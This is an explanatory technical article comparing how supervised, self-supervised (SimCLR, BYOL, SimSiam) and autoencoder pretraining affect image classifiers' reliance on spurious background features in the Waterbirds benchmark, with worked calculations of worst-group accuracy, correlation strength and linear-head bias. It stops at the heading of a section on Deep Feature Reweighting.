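# Self-supervised, autoencoder and supervised pretraining compared for robustness to spurious features

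## Spurious features, minority groups and pretraining

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the correct label in the training data but doesn't determine it. The usual example in machine vision is the background in photographs of birds. If nearly every waterbird in the training data appears over water, a classifier can score well by recognising water, but it will then mislabel a duck standing in a wood. These errors occur mostly on combinations of label and spurious feature that are rare in the training data, so a classifier can be accurate on average and still perform very poorly on a few kinds of image.

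Many image classifiers begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to turn images into useful lists of numbers. A much simpler classifier then learns the task from those numbers. Pretraining can be done with or without human labels. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, compared the two and concluded that representations learned without labels are more robust when the spurious correlation is extreme. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, pretrained without labels on biased image collections and found that the resulting classifiers still did worse on some groups of images than on average. Both results can be true because they rest on different comparisons and measurements.

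The literature on spurious features uses several names for the problem and related ideas. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcuts, dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

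### Birds on land and water

The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background.

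The core feature, which determines the label, is the bird's shape, beak and plumage. The background is the spurious feature. Each of the four combinations of label and background is a group. The two large groups are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The other two, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are called minority groups because they are rare in training.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well. Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that used a causal definition. Researchers tend to ask instead whether a correlation is relevant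 to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does harm. For the birds, relevance and generalisation matter most, because the label doesn't describe the scenery and the rule "water means waterbird" fails once the scenery changes.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

An invented set of 2,000 images is split equally between the two kinds of bird, with the same 95% agreement between bird and background. A classifier trained on similar images might give these results.

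| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Landbird on land | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All images | 2,000 | 1,912 | 95.6% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 95.6%, and its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, is 40%. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% on average and 0% on both minority groups. One that used only the bird and got 90% in every group would have the lowest average of the three but by far the highest worst-group accuracy, so choosing by average accuracy would reject the classifier most robust to the spurious feature.

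The average also depends on the mixture of images. Training images come from the training distribution, which here has 95% agreement, and evaluation images come from the test distribution, which may have a different mixture. If all four groups were equally large at test time, the classifier in the table would average 74%, with the same accuracy on each group as before.

Real networks show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds in the usual way, to reduce average error. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. Their test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, which leaves enough rare combinations to measure. They computed the average by weighting each group by its share of the training data, so the 97.3% describes accuracy on the same mix of groups as in training.

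Waterbirds images are pasted together, which limits what the dataset can show about newer systems. *SpurLens* (2025) found significant gaps on Waterbirds even in multimodal language models that had not been trained on the task, but the artificial images may cause some of the errors.

### Measuring the strength of the correlation

Let p be the share of training images in which background and label agree. Correlation strength, written r, is the Pearson correlation coefficient between background and label. When the two classes are equally large and p is the same in both, r = 2p − 1.

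Write y = +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a = +1 for water and −1 for land. The product ya is +1 when bird and background agree and −1 when they don't, so its average over the data is

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

Because the classes are balanced and y and a agree equally often in each class, both variables have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Their correlation coefficient is therefore the average of ya, which gives r = 2p − 1.

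| Agreement p | Correlation r | Conflicting images per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 500 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 250 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 50 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 10 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

At r = 1 the minority groups are empty, so the training labels fit a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background equally well. At r = 0.98 the background rule still misclassifies ten images in every thousand. The small increase from 0.98 to 1 therefore removes all the evidence in the labels that distinguishes the two rules.

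Real data fit the formula only roughly. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the Waterbirds training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Bird type and background agree in 95% of the images, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, and the correlation from these counts is about 0.87 instead of 0.9.

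The conversion matters because authors report different quantities. A "95% spurious correlation" in work on Waterbirds usually means p. Shi and colleagues report r, and their main experiments with adjustable correlation set it to 0, 0.5 or 1. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses the share of conflicting examples, 1 − p. For two balanced classes, r = 0.5 leaves five times as many conflicting images as the 95% agreement of Waterbirds. Shi and colleagues' main experiments therefore skip the range between r = 0.5 and r = 1, which includes Waterbirds.

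Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that the damage a spurious feature does depends on how strongly it correlates with the label, how easily the model can learn it, and how easily the model can learn the intended feature. A network that receives only greyscale images, for example, cannot exploit a correlation with colour, however strong. To measure the three factors together, they compared an ordinary model with one trained with extra weight on small groups, and measured how much better the reweighted model explained the worst group's test labels. On Waterbirds, this advantage grew as they raised the correlation and shrank as they added noise to the backgrounds. Two experiments at the same r can therefore differ considerably in difficulty.

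### Backbones, heads and three ways to pretrain

Shi and colleagues divide a classifier into a backbone and a linear head. The backbone is the network that turns an image into a representation, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers. The linear head computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each class and predicts the class with the highest sum. In the relevant experiments, researchers usually train the backbone first, freeze its weights, and then train only the head. The head's training data can have the same correlation as the backbone's, come from the test distribution, or contain all groups in equal numbers, and this choice can change the result considerably.

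Three families of method supply the backbone. They differ in their loss function, the quantity that training drives down.

Supervised learning trains the backbone and a classification layer together on labelled images, adjusting both until the predictions match the labels. The researcher can then discard the classification layer and keep the backbone.

Self-supervised learning takes its training signal from the images themselves. The methods compared here create two views of each image using random changes called augmentations, such as crops or colour shifts, and train the backbone to give both views similar representations. SimCLR, a contrastive method, also pushes apart the representations of views from different images. The non-contrastive methods, BYOL and SimSiam, omit this step.

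An autoencoder compresses an image into a representation, then uses a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the image from it. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction.

Without labels, the meaning of "spurious" is less obvious, because nothing during pretraining marks the bird as the object to classify. Hamidieh and colleagues define spurious features in this setting as features that correlate strongly with the core features in most training examples but are not useful for the later task. The definition therefore depends on what that task is. If someone later used the same backbone to map habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one. For bird classification, a self-supervised backbone that represents water very well is a problem only if it represents water in place of the bird.

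### Three questions behind one accuracy figure

Three questions about robustness can have different answers: whether the representation contains the core feature, whether the linear head uses it, and whether the classifier does well on minority groups. Discussions of robustness often treat these as one question and take worst-group accuracy as the answer.

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with 50%, 95% and 100% agreement between bird type and background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4% as agreement rose. On birds against a plain grey background, the same networks reached worst-group accuracies of 94.7%, 93.7% and 94%. All three had therefore learned to represent the core feature, but the background had outweighed it in the final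 prediction.

These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, and some of their ability to recognise birds may well come from there. This bears directly on any comparison of pretraining methods. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other image collections with networks trained from scratch, except where the spurious correlation was complete and the core feature was also much harder to learn than the spurious one.

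Because of that exception, we can't assume that the core feature is present in the representation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives theoretical support for this caution. It analyses a small two-layer network on a task where the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone, while a simpler spurious feature also predicts the label. During training, the spurious feature eventually suppresses the core feature, and at maximal correlation it always ends up dominant. The proof covers only a toy problem, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens with photographs. Hamidieh and colleagues tested images and found that, after self-supervised pretraining on biased data, a head trained on equally large groups still left a gap between average and worst-group accuracy. A poor representation of the core feature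 would explain that gap.

Low accuracy on minority groups might only mean that the birds are hard to recognise, so checking whether the head uses the core feature requires a separate test. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proposes comparing the classifier with a "clean" one that ignores the spurious feature. The score is |1 − A/A*|, where A is the classifier's accuracy on the minority groups and A* is the clean classifier's accuracy on the same images. In the invented table, the classifier gets 50 of the 100 minority images right. If the clean classifier got 90 right, the score would be 0.44, which suggests that the head relies heavily on the background. If it got only 55 right, the score would be 0.09, and most of the errors would come from the birds being hard to recognise. In practice, a clean classifier is rarely easy to build for natural photographs.

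A classifier can also do badly on minority groups for reasons that have little to do with the spurious correlation. The Waterbirds network that scored 60.0% on its worst test group had classified every training image correctly. It had fitted its 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning anything from them that generalised reliably to new ones. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish spurious correlation from attribute imbalance (some backgrounds are rare overall) and class imbalance (some labels are rare overall), and they find all three in Waterbirds. About 77% of its training images show landbirds and 74% have land backgrounds. A classifier that favoured "landbird" in ambiguous cases would lose accuracy on waterbirds on land, and correcting that bias would raise worst-group accuracy without changing the backbone.

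## What each training objective rewards

A model is likely to represent a feature, such as the bird's shape, if doing so lowers the pretraining loss, and may drop it otherwise. Shi and colleagues base their argument for label-free pretraining on how the objectives differ in which features lower the loss.

### Cross-entropy

A supervised network takes an image x and outputs a probability for each class. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is

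−log q(y | x),

where q(y | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A probability of 0.5 on the correct label gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.95 gives 0.07 bits and 0.05 gives 4.32 bits.

In supervised pretraining, the only way to lower the loss is to raise the probability of the correct label. The representation can omit anything in the image that doesn't help predict the label, and the loss won't increase.

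### SimCLR and temperature

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR. A training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of N images and make two views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. This gives 2N views.
2. Pass each view through the backbone to get a representation h, then through a small extra network, the projection head, to get a shorter vector z.
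3. Compute the cosine similarity between each z and every other z in the batch. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.
4. For each view i, whose partner from the same image is j, lower the loss

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ].

Losses of this form are called InfoNCE. The formula is cross-entropy for a different classification problem, which is to pick a view's partner from the other 2N − 1 views. The loss falls when partners become more similar and views of different images become less similar. After training, researchers discard the projection head and keep the backbone.

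The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on separating a view from views of similar-looking images. Suppose a view has a similarity of 0.6 with a view of a similar-looking image and 0 with a view of a very different one. At τ = 1, the first has less than twice the weight of the second in the sum. At τ = 0.1, it has about 400 times the weight, so the loss pushes apart almost only images that already look alike. Chen and colleagues tested four temperatures by training a linear classifier on the frozen backbone. ImageNet accuracy peaked at 64.4% with τ = 0.1 and fell to 58.0% with τ = 1.

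### BYOL and SimSiam

If the loss does not push different images apart, a network can trivially make two views of an image match by giving every image the same vector. Researchers call this collapse. Collapse would minimise the losses of both BYOL and SimSiam, but both methods avoid it through the way they update the weights.

BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced, uses two copies of the network. The online network processes one view, and the target network processes the other. A small additional network, the predictor, converts the online output into a prediction q of the target output z′. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the loss is

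‖q − z′‖² = 2 − 2 cos(q, z′).

Gradient descent changes only the online weights θ. The target weights ξ follow them as a moving average,

ξ ← mξ + (1 − m)θ,

where m starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training. At the start, each step therefore moves the target 0.4% of the way towards the online network.

Grill and colleagues varied the target network and the predictor in shorter training runs. BYOL reached 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet with m starting at 0.99, 18.8% with the target frozen at its random starting weights, and 0.3% with the target copying the online network at every step. Removing the predictor also destroyed the representation.

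Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL) offers a hypothesis about what its objective rewards when the predictor is optimal. The remaining loss is then the variation in the target network's output that the online network's output can't predict. Discarding information from the online output can't reduce this loss, so training favours an online network that keeps whatever helps predict the target.

SimSiam has no separate target network. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, passed both views through the same network. If z₁ and z₂ are its outputs and p₁ and p₂ are the predictor's outputs, the loss is

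−½ cos(p₁, stopgrad(z₂)) − ½ cos(p₂, stopgrad(z₁)).

The stop-gradient operation treats its argument as a constant when computing the weight update. The first term can therefore move p₁ towards z₂ but not z₂ towards p₁. When Chen and He removed the operation, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1 and ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

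SimSiam works without a moving average, so the moving average isn't essential. Grill and colleagues' results partly support this, since they still reached 66.5% without the target network when they made the predictor learn faster.

It is less clear why stop-gradient works. Chen and He suggested that it makes training alternate between two sets of variables, fitting each while the other is held fixed. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) proposes another explanation, "de-centering", in which part of the gradient counteracts the component that all the representations share. In either case, we can't predict from the loss formula alone what a BYOL or SimSiam backbone will represent, because a network that gives every input the same output would achieve the lowest possible loss.

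### Autoencoders and their variants

With E for the encoder and D for the decoder, a plain autoencoder's loss is the reconstruction error

‖x − D(E(x))‖².

*From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) gives a more general version of the autoencoder objective, in which the encoder receives a masked or corrupted copy of the image. Collapse to a constant representation isn't a solution, because it would produce the same picture for every input. The error is summed over pixels, so encoding a lake that fills half the photograph usually reduces the error much more than encoding a bird's beak does.

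Shi and colleagues also tested three probabilistic variants. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a distribution q(z | x) over possible codes z, and the decoder assigns a probability p(x | z) to the image given a code. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the image:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where the expectation is over codes drawn from q(z | x). The first term rises as reconstruction improves. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the image's code distribution departs from a fixed distribution p(z) that is the same for all images. Averaged over the data, it is at least as large as the amount of information the code carries about the image. A VAE therefore has a cost for describing the input as well as a reward.

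The β-VAE multiplies the divergence term by a constant β. Suppose that encoding the bird's shape improves the reconstruction term by 3 units and raises the divergence by 1. Encoding the shape improves the objective when β = 1 and worsens it when β = 4.

The importance-weighted autoencoder (IWAE) draws K codes for each image and raises

E[ log (1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ)/q(zₖ | x) ].

With K = 1, this is the VAE bound. A larger K gives a bound at least as close to log p(x), so training depends less on the encoder distribution fitting perfectly.

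### The argument for label-free pretraining

When two features predict the label equally well, a supervised network can reach its lowest loss with either one alone, so cross-entropy does not reward learning both. Shi and colleagues call this objective "target-driven".

They call the objectives of self-supervised methods and autoencoders "input-driven". They say these objectives encourage a network to learn more than it needs to predict the label, and to maximise the mutual information between representation and image, which is how much can be inferred about one from the other. A representation that describes the image well should include the bird as well as the water. A linear head could then use the bird, and accuracy should fall less when the background no longer matches the label.

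The argument for label-free pretraining holds only if supervised training neglects the core feature and label-free training captures it in a form that a linear head can use.

### How much the core feature can still add

The first step assumes that the two features are equally predictive. If the bird's shape fully determines the label, the background equals it only when the correlation is complete. For two balanced classes, with background and label agreeing in a share p of images, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the background is known is

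H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.95 this is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits, the lowest average cross-entropy that a rule based only on the background can achieve. A network that also used the bird could bring the loss to zero, so the core feature can reduce the loss by at most 0.29 bits per image. About three quarters of that reduction comes from the 5% of images in which bird and background conflict.

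The training signal for bird type also weakens as the network learns to use the background. In a simple model, the network's score is a weighted sum of bird type and background, each coded as +1 or −1. Gradient descent then increases the weight on bird type at a rate proportional to the average probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. This average is 0.5 at the start. Once the network has fitted the background, it assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.05 on 95% of images and 0.95 on the other 5%, so the average falls to 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095.

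| Agreement p | Uncertainty left by the background (bits) | Average wrong-label probability after fitting the background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.375 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.095 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Supervised learning gives the model an incentive to learn the core feature unless the spurious feature agrees with the label in every training example (p = 1). In Waterbirds, the background agrees with the label in 95% of training examples, so the incentive remains, but it falls to about a fifth of its initial size once the model has fit the background.

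A network can also remove the remaining 0.29 bits of loss by memorising the conflicting training images, as the Waterbirds network in the previous section did with its 56 waterbirds on land. The objective rewards getting those labels right, whether or not the method generalises.

### Simplicity bias

These figures describe what a network could gain, but training may still settle on the easier feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied this tendency, called simplicity bias. It measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. A simple feature that separates the classes with a single threshold needs one piece, while a "7-slab" feature, in which the classes alternate across seven bands, needs six.

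In Shah and colleagues' first experiments, every feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simplest one, even when 249 others, all more complex, were available. The researchers tested this by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect. They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer that could use either a linear feature or a 3-slab feature.

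In a further experiment, the simple feature predicted the label for only 95% of examples, while each 7-slab feature still allowed 100% accuracy. The networks reached about 95% on test data, and shuffling the simple feature again reduced their accuracy to chance, even though they could learn the 7-slab features perfectly from the same number of examples when the simple feature was absent. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, above what the simple feature allows, so they had probably memorised many of the examples it gets wrong.

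This is strong evidence that a supervised network can ignore a better feature, but it doesn't transfer directly to Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird type in 95% of training examples. In Shah and colleagues' data, the simple feature took values near zero on the 10% of examples where it was uninformative. A network could therefore tell which examples were uncertain, and the average uncertainty left about the label was only 0.1 bits. In Waterbirds, the background doesn't show which examples are the exceptions, so the average uncertainty left is 0.29 bits.

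Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an account of when the better feature should win. They treat a network as a compressor that minimises

(bits to describe the model) + N × (average bits to encode each label using the model),

where N is the number of training examples. A complex feature becomes worthwhile once the bits it saves on labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. If using the bird needed 1,000 bits more than using the background, the switch would come at roughly 1,200 images for 75% agreement, 3,500 for 95% and 12,400 for 99%. At 100% it would never come.

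This also suggests why a model with enough data to learn a feature by itself may not learn it when a shortcut is available. In a balanced two-class problem, a perfect feature saves 1 bit per label if it is the only feature. If a simple feature already leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the perfect feature saves just those 0.1 bits, so learning it could take about ten times as many examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones and the digit's colour was the spurious feature. They varied how predictive and how complex the features were, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted switching points and those of trained networks. But more data didn't always help. When they added complex watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, networks with enough data switched from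 using the digit to using the watermarks.

The same paper suggests a role for pretraining that differs from Shi and colleagues' argument. A network pretrained on unlabelled images could learn structure that gives the robust feature a shorter description, so that supervised training would adopt the feature with fewer examples. The paper's experiments used randomly initialised networks, so they did not test this.

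The strength of simplicity bias also depends on how the weights are updated. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small batches of examples, with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes the network learn features more evenly. On images of digits with a spurious pixel, SGD did better when the pixel was faint and Muon when it was bright. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that simplicity bias has no known generic solution, and proposes retraining the network repeatedly while blocking the directions in its weights that hold the features already learned.

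### Gradient descent in the XOR model

Two theoretical papers from 2026 study how features compete during training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves that, under a condition on the two features, the network learns the spurious one faster early in training. The proof approximates the network as almost linear in its weights. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* avoids that approximation and covers a complete training run.

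Each example in the XOR model has d inputs, each either +1 or −1. The first two determine the label, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third is the spurious feature, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples. The minority fraction is therefore λ, and r = 1 − 2λ. The remaining inputs are noise. SGD trains a two-layer network on fresh examples at every step, and the network's hidden units output zero when their total input is negative.

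The proof divides training into three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each hidden unit, the weight on the spurious input takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. Every active unit then pushes the prediction towards the spurious input.
- **Phase Ib** is also short. The weight on the spurious input grows exponentially. The core feature grows too, but with an initial push smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of the phase, the network predicts from the spurious input on typical examples.
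- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The network is now confidently correct on the majority group, so those examples produce very little gradient. Growth of the spurious weight slows, while the core feature's growth becomes exponentially small.

As d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. This happens even with enough examples to learn the core feature if the spurious input were absent.

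The theorem applies to correlations just below r = 1, which the paper calls maximally strong. It requires λ to be far smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, but some minority examples remain. The uncertainty calculation would therefore leave some reward for the core feature, but SGD still fails to learn it within the training time the proof covers.

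There is no full proof for a fixed minority share. In simulations, the core feature could overtake the spurious one when λ was large enough. Separate groups of hidden units then carried the two features, and the spurious one never disappeared completely. But in one run with 100 inputs and 90% agreement, the core feature remained heavily suppressed.

An idealised calculation for a single hidden unit gives the core feature a growth rate of

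2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

once the network has fitted the spurious input. The first factor is the same quantity as the wrong-label probability in the table above. The rate is about 0.28 at 95% agreement and 0.09 at 99%, so the core feature would take roughly three times as long to catch up at 99%. This suggests that the change near complete correlation is gradual in practice: a network trained for a fixed time could miss the core feature well before r reaches 1.

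These results support the claim that supervised networks neglect core features, and extend it somewhat to cases where the correlation is incomplete. They don't show that label-free training does better, because they cover only supervised training.

### What two views have in common

The claim that label-free objectives reward a full description of the image is weaker, at least for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. A loss that compares two views rewards information present in both. If one crop shows a duck on a lake and the other shows only the lake, only the water helps to match them.

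Chen and colleagues identified a shortcut of this kind. Crops of the same photograph tend to have similar colour histograms, which record how often each colour intensity occurs, and these histograms differ between photographs. A network can therefore match crops of the same photograph by colour alone. SimCLR includes colour distortion to make this harder. When Grill and colleagues reproduced SimCLR, its ImageNet accuracy was 67.9% with all augmentations and 40.3% with cropping alone.

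The reason is similar to the one Shi and colleagues give for supervised learning: once some features are enough for the task, learning others does little to reduce the loss. But the tasks require different amounts of information. With a batch of 4,096 images, a view has 8,191 possible partners, and identifying the right one takes up to log₂ 8,191, or about 13 bits. Knowing whether the background is land or water provides at most one bit. The background category is therefore enough for cross-entropy at p = 1 but not for SimCLR's loss. The exact colours of the water, the light and the pattern of the waves might be enough for SimCLR's loss, without any information about the bird.

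BYOL seems less vulnerable to the colour shortcut. Grill and colleagues argue that its objective rewards keeping any information the target network already represents, even when a colour histogram would be enough to tell images apart. With cropping as the only augmentation, BYOL's ImageNet accuracy fell by 13.1 points, compared with 27.6 for SimCLR. This fits their argument, but accuracy doesn't measure which features each network kept.

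Choosing augmentations also brings human judgement into label-free training. Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, derived a loss close to SimCLR's by starting from a supervised loss and replacing the average representation of a class with the average over augmented views of a single image. Lee notes that choosing augmentations can count as a type of supervision, since it specifies which changes a representation should ignore. Colour distortion, for example, discourages reliance on the colour of both the water and the plumage.

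A backbone can still retain information that its loss discourages. Chen and colleagues added random rotations to SimCLR's augmentations and then tried to predict the rotation from the network's outputs. Accuracy was 25.6% after the projection head, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but 67.6% from the backbone's representation. Because researchers discard the projection head, the loss is only a rough guide to the information the later classifier receives. Chen and colleagues also noted that it was unclear whether contrastive methods succeed because of mutual information or the particular form of their loss, which makes Shi and colleagues' argument from mutual information uncertain.

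Autoencoders fit the "input-driven" description better, since every pixel counts towards the reconstruction error. But a small representation can't hold everything, and the VAE's divergence term penalizes the information it does hold. The last step in the argument is the more doubtful one for autoencoders, because a code that is good for reconstructing an image of a bird doesn't necessarily make the bird's type easy to predict with a linear head.

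## How the classifier on top changes the result

A classifier can rely on the background even when its backbone represents the bird accurately, because the linear head is trained to predict the labels in its own training data. If those data contain the spurious correlation, the head may predict the labels best by giving the background a large weight.

### Why the background gets the larger weight

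Consider an invented backbone whose representation has two entries, each +1 or −1. The first gives the bird's type and is right for 90% of images, whatever the background. The second gives the background and is always right. With equally large classes, logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear head, gives each entry a weight of

ln(share of images where the entry agrees with the label / share where it disagrees).

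The bird entry gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If background and label agree in 95% of the head's training images, the background entry gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The background entry outweighs the bird entry when the two conflict, so the head's predictions always follow the background. This gives 95% accuracy on images like the head's training data, compared with 90% for the bird entry alone.

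If the head were trained on the same backbone, but with images in which background and label agreed only half the time, the background's weight would be ln(1) = 0 and the head would classify images by the bird.

A backbone that represents the bird better can withstand a stronger correlation. A bird entry that was right for 97% of images would get a weight of 3.48, enough to outweigh the background at 95% agreement. Accuracy with a head trained on biased data therefore depends on both the quality of the backbone and the strength of the correlation.

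Real representations have hundreds of entries that vary continuously, so their weights won't follow this formula exactly. But the pattern matches the results Kirichenko and colleagues got with plain grey backgrounds.

### Source, target and balanced heads

A source head is a linear head trained on the same correlated data as the backbone. A target head is trained on a small labelled sample of the test distribution, and a balanced head on data in which all groups are equally large. Target and balanced heads are the same if the test distribution has equal groups, but they can differ otherwise. For example, a target head trained on a test sample with three landbirds for every waterbird would favour "landbird", even if the backgrounds were unrelated to the labels.

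Shi and colleagues use source and target heads to define two measures. Linear head bias, b, is how much test accuracy improves when a target head replaces the source head:

b = test accuracy with target head − test accuracy with source head.

Shift sensitivity, s, compares the source head on the training distribution with the target head on the test distribution:

s = training-distribution accuracy with source head − test accuracy with target head.

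"Training-distribution accuracy" here means accuracy on new images with the same correlation as the training data. When we add b and s, the target head's accuracy cancels, which leaves

b + s = training-distribution accuracy with source head − test accuracy with source head.

This is the ordinary drop in accuracy after training a classifier on biased data and then using it on the test distribution.

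The invented backbone, whose bird entry is right 90% of the time, gives the following accuracies on test images where bird and background are uncorrelated.

| Agreement p in training | Source head, training distribution | Source head, test | Target head, test | b | s | Drop (b + s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 90% | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 90% | 40 | 9 | 49 |
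| 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% | 40 | 10 | 50 |

At 95% agreement, for example, the drop is 95 − 50 = 45 points, of which a target head recovers 40.

Shi and colleagues introduced s to describe the backbone's own sensitivity without the head's bias, but s doesn't remove that bias completely. The backbone is identical in every row, yet s rises from 0 to 10 because the background gives the source head a growing advantage on the training distribution. When the correlation is complete and the source head scores close to 100% on that distribution, s is about 100 minus the target head's accuracy and adds no information.

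A b near zero is also ambiguous. In the first row, b is zero because the source head already uses the bird. A backbone that kept only the background would also give a b of zero at 100% agreement, because a target head could do no better than chance. Shi and colleagues give this second explanation for the supervised network's small b in one synthetic experiment, because its target head was close to chance.

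On real images, b can include more than the spurious correlation. When the test images come from a different hospital or region, a target head can also adjust to their general appearance.

### Accuracy drops and effective robustness

Shi and colleagues call b + s "effective robustness". They credit the term to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) and say they reversed its sign, but the original definition differs in more than its sign.

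Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on ordinary and shifted test sets. They used 78 standard models, trained without any special robustness technique, to fit a trend β, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model exceeds that prediction:

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy).

They motivate the definition with two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the ordinary test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted test set but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. A model's effective robustness depends on how standard models with the same ordinary accuracy typically do on the shifted test set. If standard models that score 90% on the ordinary test set typically reach 74% on the shifted one, the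 second model has an effective robustness of +2 points. Shi and colleagues' formula would give 14 regardless of how other models did, so values from the two papers aren't comparable. "Accuracy drop" is a clearer name for b + s.

Taori and colleagues also warn that a technique can improve effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets. They therefore report relative robustness too, the change in shifted accuracy that the technique causes. On a test of whether predictions stay correct across neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the technique had lowered their average shifted accuracy.

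Shift sensitivity has the same weakness. A backbone that scores 60% on the training distribution and 58% on the test distribution has an s of 2, while one that scores 95% and 80% has an s of 15, even though it is far more accurate on both. Random guessing gives an s of zero. On satellite images, Shi and colleagues' autoencoders had the lowest average s of the three families and also the lowest worst-group accuracy.

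Shi and colleagues argue that low sensitivity matters in high-stakes uses, because accuracy measured before the shift then predicts accuracy after it. This would be valuable if the model were accurate enough to use. But s applies only if someone trains a target head. A classifier that keeps its source head loses b + s, which can be large even when s is small.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

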